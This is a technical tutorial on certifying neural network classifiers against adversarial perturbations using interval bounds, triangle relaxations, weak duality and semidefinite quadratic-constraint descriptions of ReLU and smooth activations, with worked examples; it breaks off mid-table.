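# Convex relaxations for certifying the outputs of neural network classifiers

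## What is to be proved, and the tools for proving it

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, computes a score for each of a fixed set of classes, and outputs the class with the highest score. Very small changes to the input can change which class it outputs. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples, and people often cannot tell them from the originals. Certification is the attempt to prove that no alteration of a given input, within a stated limit, changes the class.

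This is difficult because a network chains together many simple steps, some of them nonlinear, and the set of outputs it can reach is not convex. A convex relaxation replaces that set with a larger, simpler one over which a computer can efficiently minimise a linear function. If the classification is the same throughout the larger set, it is the same throughout the real one. The relaxations covered here are mostly semidefinite programs, which are convex optimisation problems over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) proposed one for networks of any depth in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, and Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) used tools from control theory to build another in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*.

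### The margin and the perturbation set

A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function to each coordinate of the result. The vector v = Wx + b is called the pre-activation. Most of what follows uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(v, 0), as the activation. The last layer has no activation, and its outputs are the scores.

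A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

v₁ = x₁ + x₂, v₂ = x₁ − x₂, z₁ = ReLU(v₁), z₂ = ReLU(v₂).

Raghunathan and colleagues use this pair of neurons to compare relaxations. To turn it into a classifier, we give class A the constant score c and class B the score z₁ + z₂. At the input (0.5, 0.2), the pre-activations are 0.7 and 0.3, so class B scores 1.0. With c = 2.5, the classifier outputs A.

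The margin against a rival class is the correct class's score minus the rival's. Here it is c − z₁ − z₂. An input is certified when a proof gives a positive lower bound on the margin against every rival over the whole perturbation set. A classifier with ten classes therefore needs nine such bounds per input.

The perturbation set is usually one of two shapes. The ℓ∞ box of radius ε contains every input whose coordinates each differ from the original by at most ε, so each pixel value in an image may change by up to ε. The ℓ2 ball of radius ε contains every input whose Euclidean distance from the original is at most ε. If the original input is the origin and ε = 1, the point (1, 1) lies in the box but outside the ball, because its distance from the origin is √2.

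Papers use different signs for the margin. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) minimises the correct score minus the rival score, while Raghunathan and colleagues maximise the rival score minus the correct one. The two problems differ only in sign. This report uses the first convention, so a bound on a margin means a lower bound, and a positive bound rules out the rival class. Some examples are simpler when one maximises an output such as z₁ + z₂, and the text says "maximise" in those cases. If the margin is c minus that output, an upper bound U on the output gives the lower bound c − U on the margin.

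### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Attacking a classifier is a way to test it with little computation. An attack starts at a point in the perturbation set and follows the gradient towards lower margins, stepping back inside the set whenever it leaves. The margin is not a convex function of the input, so the search can stop at a local minimum. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas conclude in *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming* that a local solution that does not violate the property does not guarantee that the property holds.

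A network with one input shows how badly this can go. On the interval [−1, 1], let the margin be 0.5 − s(x), where

s(x) = ReLU(100(x − 0.89)) − 2 ReLU(100(x − 0.90)) + ReLU(100(x − 0.91)).

The function s is zero except on the interval from 0.89 to 0.91, where it rises to 1 at x = 0.90 and falls again. The margin at x = 0.90 is −0.5, so an adversarial example exists. Outside the interval the gradient is zero, so an attack has no direction to follow. The interval makes up 1% of the perturbation set, so a hundred random starting points all miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

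Networks can also be deliberately trained to have counterexamples that attacks miss. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen points while resisting attacks everywhere else, then discarded every planted point that a stronger attack could find. That left 206 known counterexamples that the attacks had missed. Past defences provide less contrived evidence that attacks can miss counterexamples. Raghunathan and colleagues recount that one defence based on transforming the test inputs lasted five days, and that a single set of attacks defeated seven defences from one 2018 conference. Those defences had looked strong against the attacks available when their designers tested them.

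A method that issues proofs is sound if it never certifies an input that the network misclassifies under some permitted perturbation. Even when the mathematics is sound, the program that implements it can have bugs. Zhou and colleagues used their planted points to find bugs in three established verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools, though the winner and one other tool had only one such case each.

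### Exact verification and its cost

Given enough time, a complete method either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. The basic approach for ReLU networks is to split the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU is on (z = v) or off (z = 0). In each case the network is linear, so solving a linear program gives the smallest margin over a box. A linear program has a linear objective and linear constraints, and computers can solve it quickly.

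The small network has four cases over the box of radius 1 around the origin. To maximise z₁ + z₂:

- With both neurons on, the sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- With only the first on, it is x₁ + x₂, again at most 2.
- With only the second on, it is x₁ − x₂, at most 2.
- With both off, it is 0.

The exact maximum is therefore 2, and the smallest margin is c − 2. With c = 2.5 this margin is 0.5, which is positive, so no perturbation in the box changes the answer.

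Mixed-integer programming does the same thing with a switch for each neuron. As *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) explains, a binary variable r records whether the ReLU is active. If the pre-activation is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, the standard constraints are

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ u·r, z ≤ v − l(1 − r).

Setting r = 0 forces z = 0, and setting r = 1 forces z = v. The solver searches over the values of r for all the neurons. If fifty neurons could be either on or off, there are 2⁵⁰ settings, about 10¹⁵. Good solvers can avoid visiting most of them by using branch-and-bound. They split on one neuron, compute a quick bound for each half, and discard any half that the bound shows needs no further search. There is no guarantee that they will be able to discard many.

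Exact methods very likely cannot avoid this worst case, because finding a violating input for a ReLU network is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for a very large class of search problems where none is known. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, illustrates the link with a construction that starts from a logical formula of m clauses, each an "or" of three literals (a variable or its negation). Each clause gets four ReLUs. Three of them correspond to the literals, and each contributes 1/3 when its literal is true. The fourth subtracts the excess, so a clause with k ≥ 1 true literals contributes k/3 − (k − 1)/3 = 1/3, and a clause with none contributes 0. Soltanalian proves that rounding inputs between 0 and 1 to true-or-false values never lowers the output. The maximum output is therefore one third of the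 largest number of clauses that can be true together, and proving that the output never reaches m/3 amounts to proving that the formula has no solution.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that verification stays hard with one hidden layer, one output and any input set that contains an open region, so the difficulty does not come from the shape of the perturbation set. Nor does it depend on exact weights. Soltanalian adds that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, small random noise on every weight does not remove the worst-case difficulty, but notes that this does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

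Measurements on trained networks are more encouraging, though some images remain undecided. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won their 2026 competition by combining branch-and-bound with bound propagation (carrying linear bounds through the network layer by layer). The test covered 10,000 images for each of six image classifiers, all trained to be easier to certify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, about 5%. The timeout rate was 1.32% for one network and 14.33% for another. For the second network, the tool certified 60.28% of the test images, so the share that is truly robust could be as high as 74.61%.

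### Interval bounds and the triangle

A relaxation replaces each ReLU with constraints that the true ReLU always satisfies but that other values may satisfy too. This keeps the problem to a manageable size, but solving it may not settle whether the property holds. Most of these constraints need a range [l, u] for the pre-activation, and the simplest way to get one is interval arithmetic.

For a neuron in the first layer with weights w and bias b, the pre-activation over an ℓ∞ box of radius ε around x̄ ranges over the interval w·x̄ + b ± ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, the interval uses the Euclidean length ‖w‖₂ instead. With weights (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, the pre-activation changes by up to 0.7 over the box and up to 0.5 over the ball. To bound the next layer, one applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval, then adds the smallest possible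 values of the terms in the next weighted sum for the lower bound and the largest for the upper bound.

These first-layer ranges are exact, but later ones generally are not, because interval arithmetic treats neurons as if they varied independently. In the small network, v₁ and v₂ both range over [−2, 2], so z₁ and z₂ both range over [0, 2], and the interval upper bound on z₁ + z₂ is 4. The sum can reach 4 only if v₁ and v₂ both equal 2, which requires x₁ = 2, outside the box.

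A neuron is stable if its range shows that its ReLU is always on or always off. If l ≥ 0, it is always on and z = v; if u ≤ 0, it is always off and z = 0. A relaxation introduces no error at a stable neuron. A neuron with range [0.2, 0.9] is stable, while one with range [−0.1, 0.9] is unstable. Larger perturbation sets leave more neurons unstable, and the increase can be abrupt. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports a sharp rise in the number of ReLUs not provably stable in one network once ε passed 0.102, with no comparable jump in two others.

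For an unstable neuron the best convex region is a triangle. Two of its sides come from the definition of the ReLU, since max(v, 0) is at least 0 and at least v. The third comes from convexity: the graph of a convex function lies below the straight line joining any two of its points. The line from (l, 0) to (u, u) has slope u/(u − l), which gives

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

The corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) all lie on the graph, so the triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. Wong and Kolter built their certificates on this region, and credit an earlier exact solver that used it as one step. Letting r take any value from 0 to 1 in the mixed-integer constraints gives the same triangle. The two upper limits on z are then equal at r = (v − l)/(u − l), where they give the sloping line above.

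On the range [−1, 1], the ReLU graph is flat from (−1, 0) to the origin, then rises at 45 degrees to (1, 1). The triangle relaxation bounds the output from above with the line z = (v + 1)/2, which joins the two ends of the graph. The gap between the line and the graph is largest at v = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows any value up to 1/2. For a general range [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the largest gap is −lu/(u − l), so tighter ranges reduce it, and on [−0.1, 1] it is only 1/11.

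### Certified and undecided

In the small network, the triangle relaxation gives the upper bounds z₁ ≤ (v₁ + 2)/2 and z₂ ≤ (v₂ + 2)/2. Since v₁ + v₂ = 2x₁ and x₁ ≤ 1, adding them gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. This bound of 3 on the output lies between the true maximum, 2, and the interval bound, 4. These values give three cases for the constant score c.

| c | True smallest margin | Triangle bound | Interval bound |
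|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |

With c = 3.5, the triangle relaxation certifies the input, but interval bounds cannot. With c = 2.5, the triangle bound is negative, but no attack exists. With c = 1.5, the bound is negative and an attack exists at (1, 0), where both hidden neurons output 1. The relaxation alone is not enough to distinguish the last two cases. In both, its minimum is at x = (1, 0) with z₁ = z₂ = 1.5, values that the real network does not produce at that input.

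A sound relaxation therefore returns either "certified" or "undecided", and "undecided" means only that the bound did not prove the property. Some papers describe such a network as "deemed unsafe", which readers can easily mistake for the discovery of an attack. The competition scores these results differently. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150.

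Rewriting the network does not always make the triangle's bounds exact. For example, the maximum of two numbers is y + ReLU(x − y). For x and y between 0 and 1, the triangle on [−1, 1] allows y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, prove that no finite ReLU network computing this function gets exact bounds from the triangle on every box. The triangle is already the tightest convex description of a single ReLU, so tighter bounds require describing several neurons together, for example with quadratic constraints.

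### Weak duality and semidefinite matrices

The bound z₁ + z₂ ≤ 3 came from adding up three inequalities, the two roofs and x₁ ≤ 1. Weak duality turns this trick into a general method. Suppose the aim is to minimise f(w) over all w that satisfy g₁(w) ≥ 0, g₂(w) ≥ 0 and so on. Choose a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each constraint, and let d(λ) be the minimum of

f(w) − λ₁g₁(w) − λ₂g₂(w) − …

over every w, permitted or not. At a permitted w the subtracted terms are nonnegative, so f(w) is at least d(λ). Hence d(λ) is a lower bound on the answer.

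Consider minimising x² subject to x ≥ 1. Minimising x² − λ(x − 1) over all x gives d(λ) = λ − λ²/4. The multiplier 1 yields the bound 0.75, and the multiplier 2 yields 1, which is exact. Both bounds are valid, and their validity depends on neither the convexity of the problem nor the quality of the multipliers. A solver that stops early therefore still gives a valid bound, as long as d(λ) is evaluated correctly. Wong and Kolter used this property to set their dual variables with a formula and compute the bound in one backward pass through a modified network, without a linear-programming solver.

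When f and the constraints are quadratic, evaluating d(λ) involves checking whether a matrix is positive semidefinite. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite, written M ⪰ 0, if tᵀMt ≥ 0 for every vector t, or equivalently if it has no negative eigenvalue. A 2 × 2 symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when both diagonal entries and the determinant are nonnegative. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 5) meets this condition, since its diagonal entries are positive and its determinant is 1. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 3) is not positive semidefinite, since t = (2, −1) gives tᵀMt = 4 − 8 + 3 = −1.

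Any quadratic function of x can be written as vᵀMv, where v = (1, x) and M is a symmetric matrix of coefficients. The function is nonnegative everywhere exactly when M is positive semidefinite. In the example, γ is a valid lower bound if x² − λ(x − 1) − γ is never negative, which means that the matrix with rows (λ − γ, −λ/2) and (−λ/2, 1) is positive semidefinite. Finding the largest such γ, with λ free to vary, is a small semidefinite program. The solution is λ = 2 and γ = 1, which makes the quadratic equal to (x − 1)², and anyone can check the proof by expanding the square.

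Semidefinite matrices also describe the relaxed set. Multiplying the column (1, x) by its own transpose gives the matrix M with rows (1, x) and (x, x²), which is always positive semidefinite. Matrices of this form do not make a convex set. For example, the average of those for x = 1 and x = −1 is the identity matrix, which would require both x = 0 and x² = 1. Raghunathan and colleagues keep the condition M ⪰ 0 but drop the requirement that M come from a single vector. The resulting set is convex and contains every matrix of the original form, but it also contains others, such as the identity matrix, that can make the bound loose.

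## Describing a ReLU layer by quadratic constraints

The triangle relaxation describes a single ReLU with linear inequalities. Quadratic inequalities can also contain products, such as a neuron's output times its own pre-activation or another neuron's output. Control engineers have long used such inequalities to analyse systems with a nonlinear, time-varying or uncertain component, and Fazlyab and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks.

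Take a layer of n neurons with pre-activations v = (v₁, …, vₙ) and outputs z = φ(v), where φ applies the activation function to each coordinate. Stack v, z and the number 1 into a single column s = (v, z, 1). The layer satisfies the quadratic constraint defined by a symmetric matrix Q if

sᵀQs ≥ 0 for every v, with z = φ(v).

Because s ends in 1, a quadratic form in s can include linear and constant terms, so z₁ ≥ 0 also counts as a quadratic constraint. The usual definition in control theory omits this 1.

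These constraints replace the activation function, while the linear equations v = Wx + b are kept. The result is a relaxation that permits every value the true network can take, so a margin that is positive for all permitted values is positive for the true network. Leaving out a valid constraint can weaken the bound but leaves it valid, whereas including a constraint that the true layer violates at even one point can produce a false certificate.

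### Three constraints for one ReLU

For a single neuron, z = max(v, 0) holds exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z(z − v) = 0.

The equality forces z = 0 or z = v. If v is positive, z = 0 would violate z ≥ v, so z = v. If v is negative, z = v would violate z ≥ 0, so z = 0. If v = 0, both options give z = 0.

Plotted alone, the equality gives two full lines through the origin, one flat and one at 45 degrees. Each of the two inequalities removes half of one line, leaving the ReLU graph. A function is sector-bounded if its graph lies between two lines through the origin. The ReLU is unusual because its graph lies on the edge of its sector everywhere. Most activation functions pass through the interior, so they satisfy only an inequality such as z(z − v) ≤ 0.

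Raghunathan and colleagues built their relaxation on these three constraints, and recent work starts from them too. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses them unchanged. *(DNN)^2* (2026) rewrites each neuron as two nonnegative numbers, z and z − v, whose product is zero. A pre-activation of 0.7 becomes (0.7, 0), and one of −3 becomes (0, 3).

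### Multipliers and the layer matrix

A proof combines the constraints into one inequality by giving each a multiplier. For neuron i, the combination is

λᵢzᵢ(vᵢ − zᵢ) + νᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ) + ηᵢzᵢ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λᵢ can have either sign because the expression it multiplies is always zero. The multipliers νᵢ and ηᵢ must be nonnegative, as in weak duality.

Adding these up over the layer and doubling the result gives the matrix in Lemma 3 of Fazlyab and colleagues. In blocks that correspond to v, z and 1, its rows are

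(0, T, −ν), (T, −2T, ν + η), (−νᵀ, νᵀ + ηᵀ, 0),

where T is for now the diagonal matrix with entries λ₁, …, λₙ. Multiplying out sᵀQs returns twice the sum above. Every choice of multipliers with the right signs gives a valid Q, and the optimiser searches for the choice that proves the best bound.

Together, the three constraints describe the ReLU exactly, but the relaxation becomes loose when the proof replaces them with a single weighted sum. For example, with λ = ν = η = 1, the point v = 0, z = 1/2 gives −1/4 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/4. This is nonnegative, so the point satisfies the summed constraint, although z(z − v) = 0 excludes it. Extra constraints can therefore tighten a bound even if they exclude no values that the original constraints allowed, because the optimiser can use them to form new weighted sums.

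### Coupling neurons that share an activation

One source of extra constraints is the fact that all the neurons apply the same function. Two neurons i and j, evaluated at the same input, give two points (vᵢ, zᵢ) and (vⱼ, zⱼ) on one curve. Every chord of the ReLU graph has a slope between 0 and 1 (the function is slope-restricted), so

(zᵢ − zⱼ)² ≤ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(vᵢ − vⱼ).

The coupling constraint excludes some pairs of points that the sector constraint alone allows. For example, the points (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) both lie in the sector between the lines z = 0 and z = v, but the chord between them has slope −0.5, so no slope-restricted function passes through both. The coupling constraint excludes this pair because the left side is 0.25 and the right side is −0.5. Control theorists call the coupling constraint the constraint for a repeated nonlinearity.

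Each pair of neurons i and j has a multiplier λᵢⱼ ≥ 0, which adds λᵢⱼ to entries (i, i) and (j, j) of T and −λᵢⱼ to entries (i, j) and (j, i). For the small network with two hidden neurons, the complete matrix is as follows.

| | v₁ | v₂ | z₁ | z₂ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 0 | 0 | λ₁ + λ₁₂ | −λ₁₂ | −ν₁ |
| v₂ | 0 | 0 | −λ₁₂ | λ₂ + λ₁₂ | −ν₂ |
| z₁ | λ₁ + λ₁₂ | −λ₁₂ | −2(λ₁ + λ₁₂) | 2λ₁₂ | ν₁ + η₁ |
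| z₂ | −λ₁₂ | λ₂ + λ₁₂ | 2λ₁₂ | −2(λ₂ + λ₁₂) | ν₂ + η₂ |
| 1 | −ν₁ | −ν₂ | ν₁ + η₁ | ν₂ + η₂ | 0 |

At the input (0, 1), the pre-activations are 1 and −1 and the outputs are 1 and 0. The quadratic expression equals 2(λ₁₂ + ν₂ + η₁), which is nonnegative, as required. Fazlyab and colleagues also list T as positive semidefinite, but the free λᵢ do not guarantee this, and the inequality holds without it. Imposing it would only shrink the set of multipliers available to the optimiser.

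For ReLUs the coupling constraint has a simpler form. Expanding it and cancelling the terms with zᵢ² = zᵢvᵢ leaves

zᵢ(zⱼ − vⱼ) + zⱼ(zᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 0.

Both products are nonnegative because each multiplies two quantities that are nonnegative for a ReLU, so the constraint holds for any two ReLUs that satisfy the three constraints above. However, no weighted sum of those three constraints proves it. Such a sum contains neither v₂² nor v₂z₁, whereas the coupling constraint contains −v₂z₁. Subtracting the sum from the coupling constraint leaves a quadratic form whose matrix has 0 in the diagonal entry for v₂ and −1/2 in the entry for v₂ and z₁. The 2 × 2 block for those two variables has determinant −1/4, so the matrix is not positive semidefinite.

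The simpler form also shows that each of the two products could have its own multiplier. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) combines z ≥ 0 and z ≥ v across neurons in this way. Inequalities from other products, such as zᵢzⱼ ≥ 0, are also valid.

Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, characterise every valid quadratic constraint that has no linear or constant terms. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, v and z are both linear in the absolute values |v₁|, …, |vₙ|, which can be any nonnegative numbers. A quadratic form in v and z is therefore valid exactly when, for each of the 2ⁿ patterns, the resulting form in the absolute values is nonnegative whenever its variables are. The matrix of such a form is called copositive. For one neuron and the form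 av² + 2bvz + cz², the conditions are a ≥ 0 when the neuron is off and a + 2b + c ≥ 0 when it is on.

Ten neurons give 1,024 copositivity conditions, so Vahedi Noori and colleagues use a semidefinite approximation of copositivity in their computations. They also prove that only the ReLU and its flipped copy, min(v, 0), satisfy every constraint in the set. A quadratic form takes the same value at (v, z) and (−v, −z), so it cannot distinguish the two functions. One benefit of the extra 1 in Fazlyab and colleagues' definition is that it allows the linear constraint z ≥ 0, which excludes min(v, 0).

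### When coupling helps

Neurons in different layers can also be coupled. If the whole network uses one activation function, a neuron in the first layer and a neuron in the fourth give two points on the same curve. One can therefore stack the pre-activations of all layers into one long vector v, stack the outputs the same way, and apply the layer matrix to the whole network at once.

Fazlyab and colleagues found that coupling neurons across layers was very effective, whereas removing the coupling within a layer did not loosen their bounds. In one experiment, they bounded the outputs of random networks with two inputs, two outputs and ten neurons per layer, over a box of radius 0.1. Coupling gave visibly tighter regions, especially for the deeper networks. This evidence is limited, since the networks were small and random and the comparison consists of plots. It also covers only the chord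 constraint, with one multiplier per pair, not the larger family of products. Vahedi Noori and colleagues obtained a better bound with their complete set, but for a recurrent network in an example they call academic.

The computation grows quickly with network size. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons has 3,000 multipliers without coupling, and coupling every pair adds another 499,500. Fazlyab and colleagues report that most of the pairs were redundant, but they had no method for identifying the useful ones in advance. A compromise is to couple neurons only within blocks, which would reduce the pair multipliers in the same network to 4,500 with blocks of ten. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) combines blockwise coupling with tighter bounds on each neuron and reports less conservative results for ReLU networks.

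The coupling constraint depends on the coupled neurons having the same activation function. If a ReLU neuron and a tanh neuron both have pre-activation 1, their outputs are 1 and about 0.76, and the constraint would require 0.24² ≤ 0.24 × 0, which is false. A certificate that used it could be wrong, even though both functions have slopes between 0 and 1. The constraint fails in the same way for two leaky ReLUs, whose graphs have a small positive slope instead of a flat part, if their small slopes differ.

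If a network mixes activation functions, the relaxation must therefore drop every coupling between neurons with different activations. It can keep the couplings between neurons with the same activation, and it can keep the constraints on single neurons, since each neuron can have its own set of constraints. The couplings compare two neurons at one input, and extending them to the differences between two inputs is not valid, as the section on Lipschitz constants explains.

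### Sharpening the description with interval bounds

The constraints so far hold for every real v. Over a given perturbation set, interval bounds may show that some neurons are always active or always inactive, and some of the inequalities then become equalities. An always-active neuron has z = v, so νᵢ can take either sign, and an always-inactive neuron has z = 0, so ηᵢ can take either sign. If both neurons in a pair are always active, the chord between their points has slope 1, and if both are always inactive it has slope 0. In either case the coupling constraint is an equality, so λᵢⱼ can also take either sign.

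| Constraint | Unstable | Always active | Always inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| zᵢ(vᵢ − zᵢ) = 0 | λᵢ free | λᵢ free | λᵢ free |
| zᵢ ≥ vᵢ | νᵢ ≥ 0 | νᵢ free | νᵢ ≥ 0 |
| zᵢ ≥ 0 | ηᵢ ≥ 0 | ηᵢ ≥ 0 | ηᵢ free |
| Coupling of i and j | λᵢⱼ ≥ 0 | λᵢⱼ free if j is also always active | λᵢⱼ free if j is also always inactive |

The change of sign matters because z ≥ 0 and z ≥ v both bound the output from below. With nonnegative νᵢ and ηᵢ, an upper bound on z can come only from the quadratic equality, but a negative νᵢ gives z ≤ v directly. On the box of radius 0.1 around the input (0.5, 0.2), the small network's pre-activations range over [0.5, 0.9] and [0.1, 0.5], so both neurons are always active. Setting ν₁ = ν₂ = −1 and every other layer multiplier to zero gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ v₁ + v₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 1.2. This is the exact maximum, and with c = 2.5 it certifies a margin of 1.3.

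Lemma 4 of Fazlyab and colleagues puts the same idea into one formula for functions of the form max(αv, βv), which include the ReLU (α = 0, β = 1) and the leaky ReLU. Write αᵢ and βᵢ for the smallest and largest slope that neuron i can have over the perturbation set. For a ReLU these are 0 and 1 if the neuron is unstable, 1 and 1 if it is always active, and 0 and 0 if it is always inactive. In every case (zᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(zᵢ − βᵢvᵢ) = 0. Multiplying by −2λᵢ and expanding gives

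−2αᵢβᵢλᵢvᵢ² + 2(αᵢ + βᵢ)λᵢvᵢzᵢ − 2λᵢzᵢ².

The last term belongs in the matrix's lower-right block, which multiplies z by z. In this lemma, T contains only the pair multipliers and contributes −2T to the same block, so the correct block is −2(diag(λ) + T), where diag(λ) is the diagonal matrix of the λᵢ.

The preprint prints this block as −2T, omitting the diag(λ) term that the sum in its own appendix produces. Without that term, the true ReLU can violate the supposed constraint. For one unstable ReLU there are no pairs, so T = 0 and the printed matrix gives the expression 2λvz. At v = z = 1 with λ = −1, which the lemma permits, this equals −2. With the corrected block, the expression is 2λz(v − z), which is zero everywhere on the ReLU's graph. The appendix also prints the coupling inequality with its sign reversed.

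*Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) gives a version for ReLUs alone that avoids the problem. In that version the λᵢ are inside T, as in the table for two neurons above, and −2T is correct. The version also keeps the constraint z ≥ 0 for always-active neurons, which the general formula loses. The general formula sets αᵢ = 1 for these neurons, which turns ηᵢzᵢ into ηᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ) and so only repeats the equality z = v.

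Bounds also help with the neurons that remain unstable. In their later tutorial, Fazlyab and colleagues describe a ReLU on an interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u by

z(z − v) = 0, z(z − r) ≤ 0, (z − v)(z − r) ≤ 0,

where r = u(v − l)/(u − l) is the sloping top side of the triangle. On [−1, 1] this side is r = (v + 1)/2. If z = 0, the third constraint becomes v(v + 1)/2 ≤ 0, so v lies between −1 and 0. If z = v, the second becomes v(v − 1)/2 ≤ 0, so v lies between 0 and 1. The three constraints therefore give the ReLU graph over [−1, 1] and nothing else.

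The list no longer includes z ≥ 0, but a weighted sum recovers it. Since z² = zv, the second constraint is equivalent to z(1 − v) ≥ 0, and z = z(1 − v) + z², where both terms are nonnegative. The tutorial uses this description rather than adding (v − l)(v − u) ≤ 0 to the original three constraints because it is just as exact with one fewer constraint.

The quality of this description depends on the bounds. Fazlyab and colleagues computed the bounds with interval arithmetic in their experiments, and suggest Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation as a way to get tighter ones.

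### Constraints for the perturbation set

The perturbation set needs a description in the same form, as quadratic inequalities in the input x that hold throughout the set. For a box with lower limits lᵢ and upper limits uᵢ, each coordinate satisfies

(xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0.

The inequality (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0 holds only when xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, so imposing it on every coordinate describes the box exactly, with one multiplier γᵢ ≥ 0 per coordinate. For the box of radius 1 around the origin, the inequalities are 1 − x₁² ≥ 0 and 1 − x₂² ≥ 0. Adding all the products that mix coordinates, such as (x₁ − l₁)(u₂ − x₂) ≥ 0, would give an image with 784 pixels 1,228,528 constraints instead of 784, and Fazlyab and colleagues found that the extra constraints did not tighten their bounds. The same inequality works for a hidden neuron with known limits, and *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in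 Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* imposes it at every layer.

An ellipsoid is the set of x with ‖Ax + b‖₂ ≤ 1, for a matrix A and a vector b. It needs a single constraint,

1 − ‖Ax + b‖₂² ≥ 0,

and a single multiplier, whatever the dimension. The ℓ2 ball of radius ε around x̄ is the case ε² − ‖x − x̄‖₂² ≥ 0.

Ellipsoids also allow certificates for random noise, which may be unbounded. In their paper on probabilistic verification, Fazlyab and colleagues choose an ellipsoid that contains the noisy input with probability at least p. If a proof shows that the output is safe for every input in the ellipsoid, then the output is safe with probability at least p under the noise. For two-dimensional Gaussian noise with mean μ and covariance Σ, and p = 0.95, the ellipsoid is (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ 5.99. If only the mean and covariance are known, the 5.99 rises to 40, and the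 proof has to cover a much larger set.

A polytope is a set bounded by flat faces, given by m linear inequalities aᵢᵀx ≤ hᵢ. At any point inside, every difference hᵢ − aᵢᵀx is nonnegative, and so is the product of any two:

(hᵢ − aᵢᵀx)(hⱼ − aⱼᵀx) ≥ 0 for i ≠ j.

For the triangle with x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, the three products are x₁x₂, x₁(1 − x₁ − x₂) and x₂(1 − x₁ − x₂). At the point (−1, −1), the first product is nonnegative, as required, but the other two are negative.

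A point that violates every inequality would still satisfy all the pairwise products, since the product of two negative numbers is positive. No such point exists if the polytope is bounded and nonempty. If x violated every inequality and y satisfied them all, then moving from x to y would lower every aᵢᵀx, so continuing past y in the same direction would never leave the polytope, and the polytope would be unbounded. There are m(m − 1)/2 products for m inequalities, so a polytope with many faces needs many constraints. Fazlyab and colleagues suggest keeping only the products for pairs of faces whose planes meet inside the polytope.

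## Describing sigmoid, tanh and other smooth activations

The tanh graph lies between the edges of its sector, the lines z = 0 and z = v, and meets them only at the origin, whereas the ReLU graph follows them. At v = 1, the sector allows any output from 0 to 1, while tanh gives 0.762. Tanh therefore satisfies the inequality z(z − v) ≤ 0 but not the equality that holds for ReLU, so the multiplier has to be nonnegative.

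Adding more quadratic inequalities shrinks this enclosure but never reduces it to the curve, because no finite list of polynomial inequalities in v and z describes the tanh graph exactly over an interval. The same is true of the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). To avoid this problem, *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) proposes substitutes for tanh and softplus, ln(1 + eᵛ), that share their basic properties and that polynomial inequalities describe exactly. Polynomial inequalities can still describe existing tanh networks only approximately.

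Exact verification also becomes harder. A ReLU can be split into two linear cases, on and off, but no finite number of splits makes tanh linear. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that a robust variant of verification is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU, defined below). Without the robustness condition, verification for some smooth activations, such as arctan, is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution, a problem not known to be in NP.

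### Four sources of constraints

Fazlyab and colleagues list several properties of an activation that translate into quadratic constraints. In the table, α and β are the smallest and largest permitted slopes, and (v′, z′) is a second point on the same curve.

| Source | Inequality | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | (z − αv)(z − βv) ≤ 0 | Pre-activations near 0 |
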